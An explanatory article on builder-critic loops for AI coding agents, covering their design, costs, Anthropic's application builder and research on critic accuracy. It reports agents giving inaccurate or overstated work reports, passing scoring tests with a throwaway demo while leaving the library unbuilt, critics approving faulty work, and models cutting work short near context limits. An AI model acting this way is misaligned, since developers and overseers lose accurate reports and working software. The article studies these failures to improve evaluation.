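# Builder-critic loops for autonomous software generation: how to design them, what they cost and when they help

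## What a builder-critic loop is

A builder-critic loop is a way of producing software with two AI agents, a builder and a critic. The builder writes the program. The critic checks it against written requirements and reports any faults, and the builder edits the program in response. The two alternate until the critic approves the work or the run reaches a limit on rounds, time or money. Researchers and companies also call the builder a generator, implementer, player, writer or executor, and the critic an evaluator, reviewer, coach, adversary or verifier.

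### Agents, context windows and harnesses

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers usually charge by the token. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the files it has opened. A model stops after answering a prompt. It has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains.

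An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps through tools. In a coding agent, the model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the context window for the next step. Hugging Face uses "harness" only for the code that runs these steps, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) uses "harness" for everything in an agent except the model. The broader sense suits builder-critic loops, where the harness also assigns the roles, passes messages and determines when the loop stops.

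Long jobs fill the context window. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes two remedies. Compaction summarises the earlier conversation so that the same agent can carry on with a shorter history. A reset starts a new agent in a fresh context, with only the files or notes that the previous agent left for it.

### The loop step by step

Harnesses differ in detail, but most follow this pattern:

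1. **Specification.** A person or a planning agent writes down what the software must do. The conditions for approval are the acceptance criteria.
2. **Build.** The builder writes a first version.
3. **Check.** The critic examines that version against the acceptance criteria.
4. **Report.** The critic either approves the software or lists its faults, preferably with the evidence for each.
5. **Edit.** The builder changes the software in response, and the run returns to step 3.
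6. **Stop.** The harness ends the run when the critic approves or when the run reaches its limit.

A round is one pass of building or editing followed by one pass of criticism. A run that ends at its limit still delivers software, but the critic has not approved it.

Anthropic's application builder took its two roles from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 method for training neural networks to produce realistic data such as images. A generator turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real training data. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) defines a single quantity that the discriminator D is trained to increase and the generator G is trained to decrease: the average of log D(x) over real examples x, plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise inputs z. Each training step adjusts the discriminator's parameters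 so that it better distinguishes a batch of real examples from a batch of generated ones. Training also adjusts the generator's parameters, and *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) describes the two networks as "trained simultaneously".

Most builder-critic loops change only the software and leave both models' parameters as they were, although some researchers do train such pairs against each other. The critic checks the software against written criteria and sends the builder a report as text, whereas the discriminator in a generative adversarial network compares samples with real data, and its judgment reaches the generator as a numerical correction. Without training, a critic does not become harder to fool as the builder improves. If it overlooks a kind of fault in the first round, it may well overlook the same kind in the tenth, unless someone rewrites its instructions.

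### Why the builder does not grade itself

A cheaper design would have one agent build the software and then judge it. Anthropic reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human would call it mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. This is one engineer's account of in-house runs, but measurements of other agents support it.

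In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents wrote for developers in real sessions. They found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate collection of claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, the most common kind was overstated success. One agent said its change ensured that certain database tables would exist, but its routine discarded every database command. The user found out after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

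Agents also build on their own mistakes. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on extending software features over two to ten stages with no outside feedback. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed 49.3% of whole features.

A second agent is still too lenient when it judges the builder's work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave finished patches (sets of code changes) to a second agent running on the same model as the builder. This reviewer could read the code but not run it, and it estimated the chance that the patch was correct. Across 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers predicted a 73% success rate, but the actual rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77%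 against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%.

When reviewers were told to look for bugs, the share of failing patches they gave at least a 70% chance of passing fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about as much for good patches as for bad ones, so the new prompt didn't make it better at telling them apart.

Anthropic makes a modest case for a separate critic. The critic is still a language model inclined to be generous, but Anthropic found it much easier to make the critic sceptical through its instructions than to make a builder critical of its own work. The fresh context also helps. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5 and found that the chance of a model rating a working patch above a broken one was 0.99 in a new conversation and 0.92 in the conversation where it had written the patch.

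### Three ways to check a program

**Running tests** means executing the program on prepared inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Tests are quick to repeat and give a definite result, but only for the behaviour they cover. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents asked to deliver a software library. When the agents could run the scoring tests as they worked, they passed them by writing the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library itself unused or missing. Without access to those tests, they built too little of the library.

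**Using the finished program** means operating it as a customer would. The critic in Anthropic's application builder, for example, opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it. This can expose faults that appear only when parts run together. Using the program takes longer than running tests, and it misses faults in anything the critic does not try.

**Reading the code**, or static review, needs no working installation and can check behaviour that nobody has written a test for. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' cases, a patch added a field to the data that a library catalogue retrieves. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the response. That reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of success, while the ordinary reviewer gave it 85%, and the patch failed. Reading can also mislead, because wrong code often looks sensible.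 In a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the patch also failed, but an agent that had seen it put the chance of success at 82%, compared with 45% from an agent that had seen only the request.

### Scoring a critic

A critic can err by approving software that is wrong (false acceptance) or rejecting software that is right (false rejection). The pass rate is the share of tasks whose final software passes all the hidden tests, which neither agent can see.

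Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured both errors with six current models, among them GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java programs. When the models had to explain each rejection and propose a fix, they falsely rejected 5.9% of the right programs and falsely accepted 0.8% of the wrong ones, after corrections to mislabelled programs. For 100 programs of which 10 are wrong, those rates give the following:

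| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right programs | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| 10 wrong programs | 0.1 | 9.9 |

About a third of the rejections are false, although the false-rejection rate is below 6%, because right programs so outnumber wrong ones.

The effect on the pass rate depends on the edits made after review. In Farrag's data, 93% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the task's tests, which would fix 9.2 of the 10 buggy programs. Of the edits to programs that reviewers had wrongly rejected, 29% failed the tests or did not run, though that figure rests on only 121 edits. Such edits would break about 1.5 of the 90 correct programs. The pass rate would rise from 90% to roughly 97.7%.

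The fix rate, the share of wrong drafts that a review makes right, is 92% in this example. The break rate, the share of right drafts that it makes wrong, is 1.7%. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general relation, where p is the pass rate before review:

change in pass rate = (1 − p) × fix rate − p × break rate

When p is 90%, the pass rate rises by 7.7 points. When p is 99%, the same two rates would lower it by almost a point, because so few wrong drafts remain to fix. However, critics look more accurate on short programs, and a critic reviewing a whole application is unlikely to have a false-acceptance rate as low as 0.8%.

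### Experiments from 2023, and later results

Early work used the same model as builder and critic. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it, for at most four rounds. Each revision prompt contained all the earlier drafts and criticisms. Across seven tasks and three models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. On a task of making programs run faster, the share of programs GPT-4 improved rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. In one illustration, the model criticised a program for adding the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, then revised it to use the formula N(N+1)/2.

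GPT-4's math score barely improved, from 92.9% to 93.1%, because errors were hard to spot. ChatGPT responded that everything looked good for 94% of the problems. Scores rose by more than five points when an outside source indicated whether the answer was wrong.

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested whether repairing failed programs solves more tasks than generating the same number of programs from scratch. They ran each draft program against the task's tests. If a draft failed, a model explained the failure, and a model then used the explanation to write a repaired program. They tried Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short Python problems from two collections, HumanEval and a sample of 300 from APPS. A task counted as solved if any program passed all its tests.

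At equal budgets, self-repair had modest gains over fresh attempts, up to 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and up to 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. The results depended on how the budget was divided. Ten GPT-4 drafts with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 fresh drafts, while two drafts with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22 fresh drafts. Better feedback made a larger difference. When a stronger model explained a weaker model's failures, repair beat both fresh attempts and unaided self-repair at every budget.

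Olausson and colleagues also recruited 16 human programmers to explain 40 of GPT-4's failing programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations, compared with 33.3% with its own. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans' explanations. The experiment isolates the critic's contribution to the loop, though it used self-contained puzzles with complete tests, which real projects seldom have.

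A model can learn from tests that something is wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 without such outside information. The model answered school mathematics problems, reviewed its answers and answered again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right. With the answer key used this way, GPT-4 reached 97.5%.

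Later results are more mixed. Zhang tested unaided revision with 29 openly available models on reading, arithmetic and causal reasoning, and accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on arithmetic, even though its revisions made 19.1% of its correct answers wrong. For code, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did worse when they saw their failed program than when they started again, because they tended to make local edits to it. The two methods tied at 7 billion parameters.

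Larger models vary in how much they gain from reviewing their own drafts. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), self-review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 71.6% to 84.5% but did not change Claude Opus 4.7's. Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested Self-Refine with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 105 programming problems. The pass rate was 77% both with and without Self-Refine, and it was also 77% when a separate agent on the same model did the review.

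## Worked example: an application built from a one-sentence request

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a system that turns a request of one to four sentences into a working web application without human help during the run. Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, divided the work among three agents, all running on Claude models: a planner that writes the specification, a builder and a critic. Block, a payments company, built a comparable pair of agents called the coach and the player.

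The first of the system's two main versions ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and took ten stages to build a program for making retro video games, with a check after each stage. The second ran on Opus 4.6 and built a music workstation in one long stretch before the first check.

### From a sentence to a specification

The planner wrote the detailed specification that users of an earlier harness had to supply themselves. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes that harness, in which a setup agent prepared the project and broke the specification into a list of features, and a coding agent wrote the program over many sessions.

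In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) explain that each session started in a fresh context, read a progress file, chose one unfinished feature from the list, built it and tried it in a browser. The list included steps for testing each feature. For a chat application, the agent might have to send a message, reload the page and confirm that the message was still there. The finished applications often looked impressive but had bugs that appeared in use. The list could run to hundreds of features, and later sessions had to follow it even where it contained design mistakes.

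Rajasekaran told the new planner to be ambitious about what the product should do but to leave out detailed technical instructions, because a wrong technical decision at this point would affect everything the builder did afterwards. The planner also had to look for places where AI features would be useful.

The one-sentence request was for a game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor, behaviours for the game's entities, and a mode for playing the result. Sprites are the small images that make up a two-dimensional game, and entities are its characters and objects. The planner expanded this into a specification with 16 features, adding animation, sound effects and music, AI help with drawing sprites and designing levels, and a way to share finished games by link.

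The planner named the product RetroForge. In an excerpt Rajasekaran published, the planner describes a dashboard for the user's projects through user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants to do and why. In one story, a user wants to duplicate a project to reuse earlier work in a new game. In another, a user wants a confirmation message before the program deletes a project. The excerpt also lists what each project contains, including its screen resolution, tile size and colour palette.

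### A contract for each stage

User stories are too loose to test. A story about designing a level, for example, doesn't specify which tools the editor needs or what should happen when the user drags the mouse. So before each stage, which Rajasekaran calls a sprint, the builder and critic agreed on a contract. The builder proposed what it would make and how to verify it, and the critic checked the proposal for excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases. They exchanged text files until they agreed, and the builder wrote no code for the stage before then.

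Each stage's contract listed its acceptance criteria. The contract for stage 3, which covered the level editor, had 27. One required that dragging the mouse fill a rectangle with the selected tile, and another that users be able to select and delete the points where entities enter the level. Criteria this narrow help the builder as well as the critic, because a failed one identifies the behaviour that needs fixing. Prabaker and Wilson found that broad criteria tend to produce broad complaints.

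The planner did not take part in these negotiations. Its specification set the product's scope, and the harness regularly showed it to the builder and critic again. Because the builder helps write the test for its own work, the arrangement depends on the critic rejecting tests that are too easy.

### How the critic checked the application

The builder wrote a web interface, a server and a database, and used git to record changes to the code. At the end of each stage, it reviewed its own work before passing it on.

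The critic then used Playwright, a tool that lets software control a web browser, to click through the running application. It also sent requests directly to the server and inspected the database. After going through the contract, it graded the stage on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the stage failed and the builder received a detailed report.

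Rajasekaran published three of the faults that the critic found in the game maker:

- **Filling a rectangle.** The tool placed tiles only where the drag started and ended. The builder had written a function to fill the whole area, but releasing the mouse button did not trigger it properly.
- **Deleting an entity's entry point.** The Delete key worked only if two values were set, and clicking an entity set just one of them. The critic gave the file and line number, and proposed a corrected condition.
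- **Reordering animation frames.** The server had a rule for requests to "reorder", but it came after a more general rule that expected a frame number. The server tried to read the word "reorder" as a number and returned an error.

In all three cases the builder had written most of the feature, but a small mistake stopped it from working. A critic that only read the code could easily have seen the right functions and missed the mistake. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the frame-ordering fault had passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

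The critic did not see the builder's reasoning. Anthropic's team tried giving it the builder's traces, the full records of an agent's reasoning and actions, but preferred a structured handoff. A critic that reads the builder's trace can pick up the builder's mistaken confidence. Prabaker and Wilson also advise having the critic report what is wrong with the product and leave the diagnosis to the builder. The published reports go further, giving a line number and a proposed correction for the Delete key.

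### The game maker compared with a solo run

Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent on the same model, Opus 4.5. The solo run took 20 minutes and cost $9. The run with all three agents took six hours and cost $200, which is 18 times as long and 22 times as expensive.

At first the solo application looked about right. It had a sprite editor with a canvas, a palette and a preview, although fixed-height panels left much of the window empty. In play mode, the entities, a score and a health display appeared on the screen, but the arrow keys and space bar did nothing. The code that defined the entities was no longer connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing on the screen showed where the problem was.

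The three-agent version was playable. The character moved and collided with the walls, the editors had more features and were easier to use, and a built-in assistant could generate parts of a game from a written request. But after one jump the character overlapped the platform it had landed on, and a wall too high to jump left Rajasekaran stuck. Neither version made clear that the user had to create sprites and entities before filling a level.

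Whether a game is playable or broken doesn't depend much on taste. But each system was run only once, the person who built the harness judged the results, and the systems differed in more than the critic. The solo agent worked from one sentence, while the other builder had a specification with 16 features, a contract for every stage, a critic and a much larger budget. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the critic, or whether spending $200 on repeated solo attempts would also have produced a working game. The controlled comparisons discussed later hold the budget equal.

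Prabaker and Wilson credit the critic, because it launched the game and tried to play it. Their explanation is plausible, since a few seconds of play would have exposed the solo game's failure. A run with the planner but no critic would have tested it, but neither account reports one on Opus 4.5.

### Tuning the critic

The critic needed a lot of work before it was useful. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the stage anyway. It also tested the obvious path through a feature and skipped the unusual cases, so it missed subtler bugs.

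Rajasekaran corrected this by reading the critic's logs for cases where its judgment differed from a human's, changing its instructions to handle such cases, and running the system again. The grading seemed reasonable after several rounds.

Prabaker and Wilson recommend reading the complete trace, because a summary can name a mistake but omit what made it look sensible to the agent. To understand this for a browser agent, their colleagues imagined using a web page with their eyes shut, opening them now and then for a still image and closing them again before each click. A critic that works from screenshots can miss things obvious to a person watching the screen continuously. The team also had Claude scan long traces for the point where a run went wrong, but still preferred to read them by hand.

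Even with the tuned instructions, the finished game maker had small layout problems, awkward interactions, and undiscovered bugs in deeply nested features that the critic had not tried thoroughly. The instructions also reflect one person's standards. Prabaker and Wilson aim to correct weaknesses that a model shows on many projects, so that the instructions can be reused, but their experiments centred on web applications.

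### Grading visual design

Rajasekaran had first tried the loop on the design of web pages. Asking whether a page is beautiful gave inconsistent answers. The critic did better when it had to judge whether the page followed stated principles, which took the form of four criteria:

- **Design quality:** whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own character.
- **Originality:** whether someone made deliberate choices, or accepted templates and default components. Purple gradients over white cards, a common sign of AI-generated design, fail here.
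- **Craft:** whether spacing, contrast, colour and the hierarchy of text are technically sound.
- **Functionality:** whether users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete their tasks without guessing.

Rajasekaran gave design quality and originality more weight because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. The critic also received sample designs with detailed scores, which brought its judgments closer to Rajasekaran's taste and made its scores drift less between rounds.

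Each design went through 5 to 15 rounds. The critic browsed the live page, took screenshots, scored the design on the four criteria and wrote a critique. The builder then either refined the design or dropped it for a different style, depending on how the scores were moving. A full run could take four hours.

One request was for a Dutch art museum's website. By the ninth round, the builder had produced a polished dark page, much as Rajasekaran expected. In the tenth, it replaced the page with a three-dimensional gallery that had a checkered floor, paintings on the walls and doorways between rooms. Rajasekaran had not seen that kind of leap when a builder made only one attempt. In later experiments on Opus 4.6, Prabaker and Wilson saw critics return explicit requests to start over when the work stopped improving.

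Rajasekaran regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one, even though the critic's scores generally rose and then levelled off. The designs also grew more complicated as the builder produced something more ambitious after each critique. Rajasekaran does not explain the preference for middle versions, but a likely reason is that the written criteria capture only part of what a person likes. Once a design meets most of them, further changes can raise the score without improving the page, and extra complexity can make it worse. For visual work, it is therefore better to keep every version and let a person choose.

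The criteria also affected the builder directly, because its instructions included them. Even before any criticism, its first drafts were noticeably better than pages made without such guidance. A phrase comparing the best designs to museum pieces pushed the pages towards a similar look. Some of the improvement that people might credit to criticism can therefore come from giving the builder the criteria.

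### Removing parts one at a time

The first full harness worked but was slow and expensive. Rajasekaran reasoned that every part of a harness rests on an assumption that the model can't do something alone, which may no longer be true of a newer model.

Models can lose track of a long job as the context window fills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed what Anthropic calls context anxiety: it hurried to finish when it judged that it was near the limit. Context resets, which hand the job to a new agent, fixed this where compaction had not. However, resets use extra tokens and time, they complicate the harness, and the new agent has only the information in the handoff.

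Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the same harness ran on Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished prematurely and the resets had become "dead weight". The game maker therefore ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Prabaker and Wilson say that Opus 4.5 still had the problem and Opus 4.6 did not. The two written accounts agree that the change came with Opus 4.5 and are probably right, but the conflicting account is a good reason to test for the behaviour instead of relying on a model's name.

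Compaction also loses detail with each summary, and repeated summaries can drift from what happened. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions the newer model still occasionally suggests starting a new session or cuts its work short. This happens most often when the harness displays the number of tokens remaining, so the guide advises hiding the count where possible.

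Rajasekaran first cut back the rest of the harness drastically to simplify it. The smaller version performed worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one part at a time and examined the result.

Opus 4.6 came out during this work, and the division into stages was removed first because the new model could build coherently for more than two hours without it. The planner was kept because without one the builder started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The critic was also kept, but it now ran only after the builder had finished the whole application.

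The game maker was at the edge of what Opus 4.5 could do alone, and the critic caught significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle many such tasks unaided, so the critic was an unnecessary expense on those, but it still helped with the parts of an application that the model could not yet build reliably. Rajasekaran concluded that a critic is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. Because the model and the harness changed during the same period, this conclusion is an engineer's judgment from reading the runs, not a measured effect.

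### The music workstation

The simplified harness received a one-line request for a full music workstation, a program for composing, recording and mixing songs, that would run in a web browser. The run on Opus 4.6 took 3 hours 50 minutes and cost $124.70. Planning took less than five minutes and cost $0.46. Rajasekaran also gives the time and price of the three rounds that followed:

| Round | Build time | Check time | Build cost | Check cost |
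|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 7 min | 8.8 min | $71.08 | $3.24 |
| 2 | 1 h 2 min | 6.8 min | $36.89 | $3.09 |
| 3 | 10.9 min | 9.6 min | $5.88 | $4.06 |

The three checks together cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The critic's full cost was higher because its reports led to two more rounds of building. If the run had stopped after the first build, it would have cost $71.54 and taken about 2 hours 12 minutes. The checks and the two extra rounds added $53.16 and about 1 hour 38 minutes.

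In the first round, the critic praised the application's appearance, its AI assistant and its server, but found that several central features were displayed without being usable. The specification had asked for sound clips that users could move along the timeline, control panels for the instruments, such as synthesiser knobs or drum pads, and graphical editors for the sound effects. The application had none of these.

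The second check found that the record button changed state when pressed but captured nothing from the microphone. Users still could not split clips or resize them by dragging an edge. The effects now had numeric sliders but no graphs, so another hour of building had only partly fixed the problems in the first report. The builder worked for 11 more minutes before the third and last check, whose findings Rajasekaran does not quote.

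The finished program had a working timeline, mixer and playback controls. Its assistant could set a tempo, write a melody, add drums and adjust the mix, and Rajasekaran made a short piece of music entirely by typing requests. The music was poor. Claude could not hear it, so the critic could confirm that the controls worked but could not judge the sound.

The workstation cost less than the game maker, but the two runs used different models on different products, so the difference in cost does not measure what the simpler harness saved. Rajasekaran also did not report a solo run for comparison. The faults the critic reported are better evidence of its usefulness here, because they show specific features that Opus 4.6 had left unfinished when it handed over its work.

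### Later use and a small replication

Anthropic has since made the loop into a product feature called outcomes, announced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The user writes the criteria, and a separate grader with its own context window checks the agent's work against them. The loop currently defaults to three rounds and allows at most 20, according to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*.

In the company's tests, outcomes raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That fits Rajasekaran's conclusion about when a critic is worth using. The announcement doesn't include the model or the number of tasks, and the two results it reports separately are for text documents and slide presentations, not software.

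Anthropic has also continued to remove instructions that newer models do not need. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic cut more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 says that instructions written for older models can make the model's work worse, but it still recommends a separate critic for long jobs. Anthropic says agents that check the work in a fresh context tend to do better than self-criticism.

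A developer who publishes as ridermw tried to reproduce the three-agent design in March 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4. Each system had one counted run on each of five small and medium programming tasks. The three agents passed four tasks and a solo agent passed three, but the three agents took 1.8 times as long. The critic decided which runs passed, and its grades were sometimes generous. It gave one program 8 out of 10 for functionality when half of the visible tests failed.

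The two systems' results differed on only one of the five tasks, a notification feature for a web application. The critic approved the first version of that feature, so its feedback cannot have caused the difference. The planner's specification may have helped, or the result may have been chance. On two other tasks the critic rejected a first version and accepted a better one, but the solo agent also passed those tasks. Five tasks are too few to settle much, but they show why a gain from adding a planner and a critic together should not be credited to the critic alone.

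Prabaker and Wilson recommend the complete system mainly for new projects. An existing product has its own technology and design conventions, and the critic would need criteria that match them. Scores help track progress within one run but do not compare well between products. Prabaker did not name any internal production tool that the harness had built from start to finish. For everyday work, the team reuses parts of the design, such as having one agent fix a bug and another evaluate the fix.

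## Setting the standard the critic checks against

A critic can judge software against the project's existing tests, tests that the agents write for the task, a rubric, or the requirements alone. A rubric is a list of criteria that the critic grades one by one. Each standard exposes different faults:

| Standard | What it catches | What it misses | What it takes to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing test suite | Changes that break behaviour the project already tests | New features, and old behaviour that has no test | No writing, but a working installation |
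| Agent-written tests | Faults in new behaviour, if the expected results are right | Faults that come from a misunderstanding the tests share | An agent run for each task, and a check of the expected results |
| Rubric | Missing requirements, fixes in the wrong place, unrelated changes | Anything its author left out, and many runtime faults if the critic only reads | An agent run to study the project, and preferably a person's review |
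| Reading the code against the requirements | Faulty logic, including cases without a test | Faults that appear only when parts run together | Nothing beyond the requirements |

For a change to an existing product, it makes sense to combine the old tests with a rubric or a set of acceptance criteria. The tests check that existing features still work, and the rubric or criteria define the new behaviour.

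### Existing tests

People usually wrote the existing test suite before the builder started, so the builder's mistakes cannot have shaped it. Such a suite is most useful for rewrites, because the old program's tests still describe what the new one must do, as in the port of Bun discussed later.

Existing tests cover much less of a new feature. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran open-source projects' test suites on 1,877 accepted contributions from coding agents. The existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. They executed none of the changed lines in 64.8% of the Python contributions, so a critic that relied on them could have approved that work without running any of the new code. Even when a test executes a line, it may not check the result.

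Tests covered error-handling code the least. They missed 81.0% of the new lines in Python's error-handling blocks and 86.0% in Java's, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. Acceptance criteria should therefore specify what happens when an input is invalid or a connection fails.

A test suite can also be broken. Farrag found that the tests released with one collection of Python exercises contained checks that never ran. All 533 entries labelled correct passed, but so did 252 buggy programs. Once the checks ran, every buggy program failed, as did 26 of the entries labelled correct. Before relying on a suite, it is worth confirming that a deliberately broken version of the program fails it.

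### Tests written by the agents

If a builder misinterprets a requirement, it may write the same error into a test's expected result, and the incorrect code will then pass that test.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, describe a Java library function that compares two pieces of text. It should treat them as equal if their characters match, even when they are stored as different types of object. The buggy version returned "false" for two copies of "abc" stored as different types, and a model that saw this version wrote a test requiring "false".

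Zhao and colleagues asked 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, to write tests for 318 methods with real bugs. When the models were given the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests required the buggy behaviour and only 2.98% exposed the bug. When they were given the corrected code, 0.46% required the buggy behaviour and 8.51% exposed the bug. The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from corrected code also tended to write the most tests requiring the buggy behaviour when given buggy code.

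*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how well models' tests catch faults in solutions to Python exercises. Across five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the models caught 14% of the faults when they wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, as a builder normally would, and 25% when they wrote tests in a fresh context with only the task description. A test counted as catching a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

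When Haiku 4.5 saw the code and then checked its own tests, it wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Both sets executed about 97% of the code, so the difference did not show up in coverage. Even when the descriptions were deliberately vague, tests based on them caught more faults than tests based on both the original description and the code.

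The critic should write its tests from the requirements before it opens the builder's code. If nobody wrote the requirements down, one model call can infer a description of the intended behaviour from the code, and a second can write tests from that description without seeing the code. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, this raised the average number of buggy methods caught from 45 to 73 out of 318. When the second call was given both the description and the code, its tests caught only 52, which suggests that the code has to be withheld.

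Even tests written independently of the code miss many faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), Konstantinou and colleagues report that model-written suites caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the model had explicit specifications and inputs known to trigger them. They deliberately kept faults that were hard to expose, so these rates probably understate performance on ordinary bugs. Still, passing agent-written tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. A later section covers how researchers have trained critics to write better tests.

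Tests might still help the builder while it works. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the issues and wrote new test files for 83.6% of them. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote new test files for only 2.4%.

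Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions. When they told GPT-5.2 to write new test files, it again solved 359 issues but produced 19.8% more output tokens. It solved 27 issues it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, it used 49.0% fewer input tokens and solved 304 issues instead of 317. That difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, so the tests may still have helped.

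Most of these test files were closer to notes than to a standard. When Opus 4.5 solved issues with new test files, it wrote an average of 20 statements that printed a value and only 5 that checked one. Printing values can help a builder understand a program, but a critic should not approve the work just because such a file runs without an error.

### Writing a criterion that a critic can check

A useful criterion describes a starting situation, an action and a result that the critic can observe. For *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), human reviewers checked that each requirement was observable through the software's public interface (the parts its users can reach) and allowed different valid implementations.

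Suppose the request is that "users can import contacts from a spreadsheet without problems". A critic could approve almost anything under that wording. These three criteria are easier to test:

1. Starting from an empty address book, importing a file with three complete rows adds three contacts with the names and email addresses in the file.
2. If the second of three rows has no email address, the program displays a message giving that row's number.
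3. Importing the same complete file a second time leaves three contacts in the address book, not six.

The critic can run each one, as it could with the contracts in Anthropic's application builder, and none of them specifies how to write the code.

The third criterion also settles how a second import should handle duplicates, which the original request left open. It could skip them, update the existing contacts or ask the user what to do. A model can propose an answer, but someone who knows what the product is for should choose. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) treats AI-written criteria as candidates until a user edits or approves them. It has several models write criteria for the same requirement and uses disagreements between their outputs to show the user where to look more closely.

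Splitting a broad question also makes grading somewhat more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides the correctness of a coding agent's run into three questions: whether it meets the requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of errors. Averaging the three scores gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for a single question.

### Agentic Rubrics: criteria based on the code

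Criteria written from a bug report alone can be vague about where the problem lies. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent study the project first. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the files and read the relevant code but did not attempt a fix. It then wrote a rubric, usually with more than 20 criteria, under four headings:

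- **File change:** the edits are small and in the right place.
- **Spec alignment:** the patch does what the issue asks.
- **Integrity:** the patch does not weaken tests or make unrelated changes.
- **Runtime:** the code should behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, according to its importance. A second model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the patch and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or not met without running anything. The score is:

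score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

If a patch meets criteria with weights 3, 3 and 2 but fails another with weight 2, it scores 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8.

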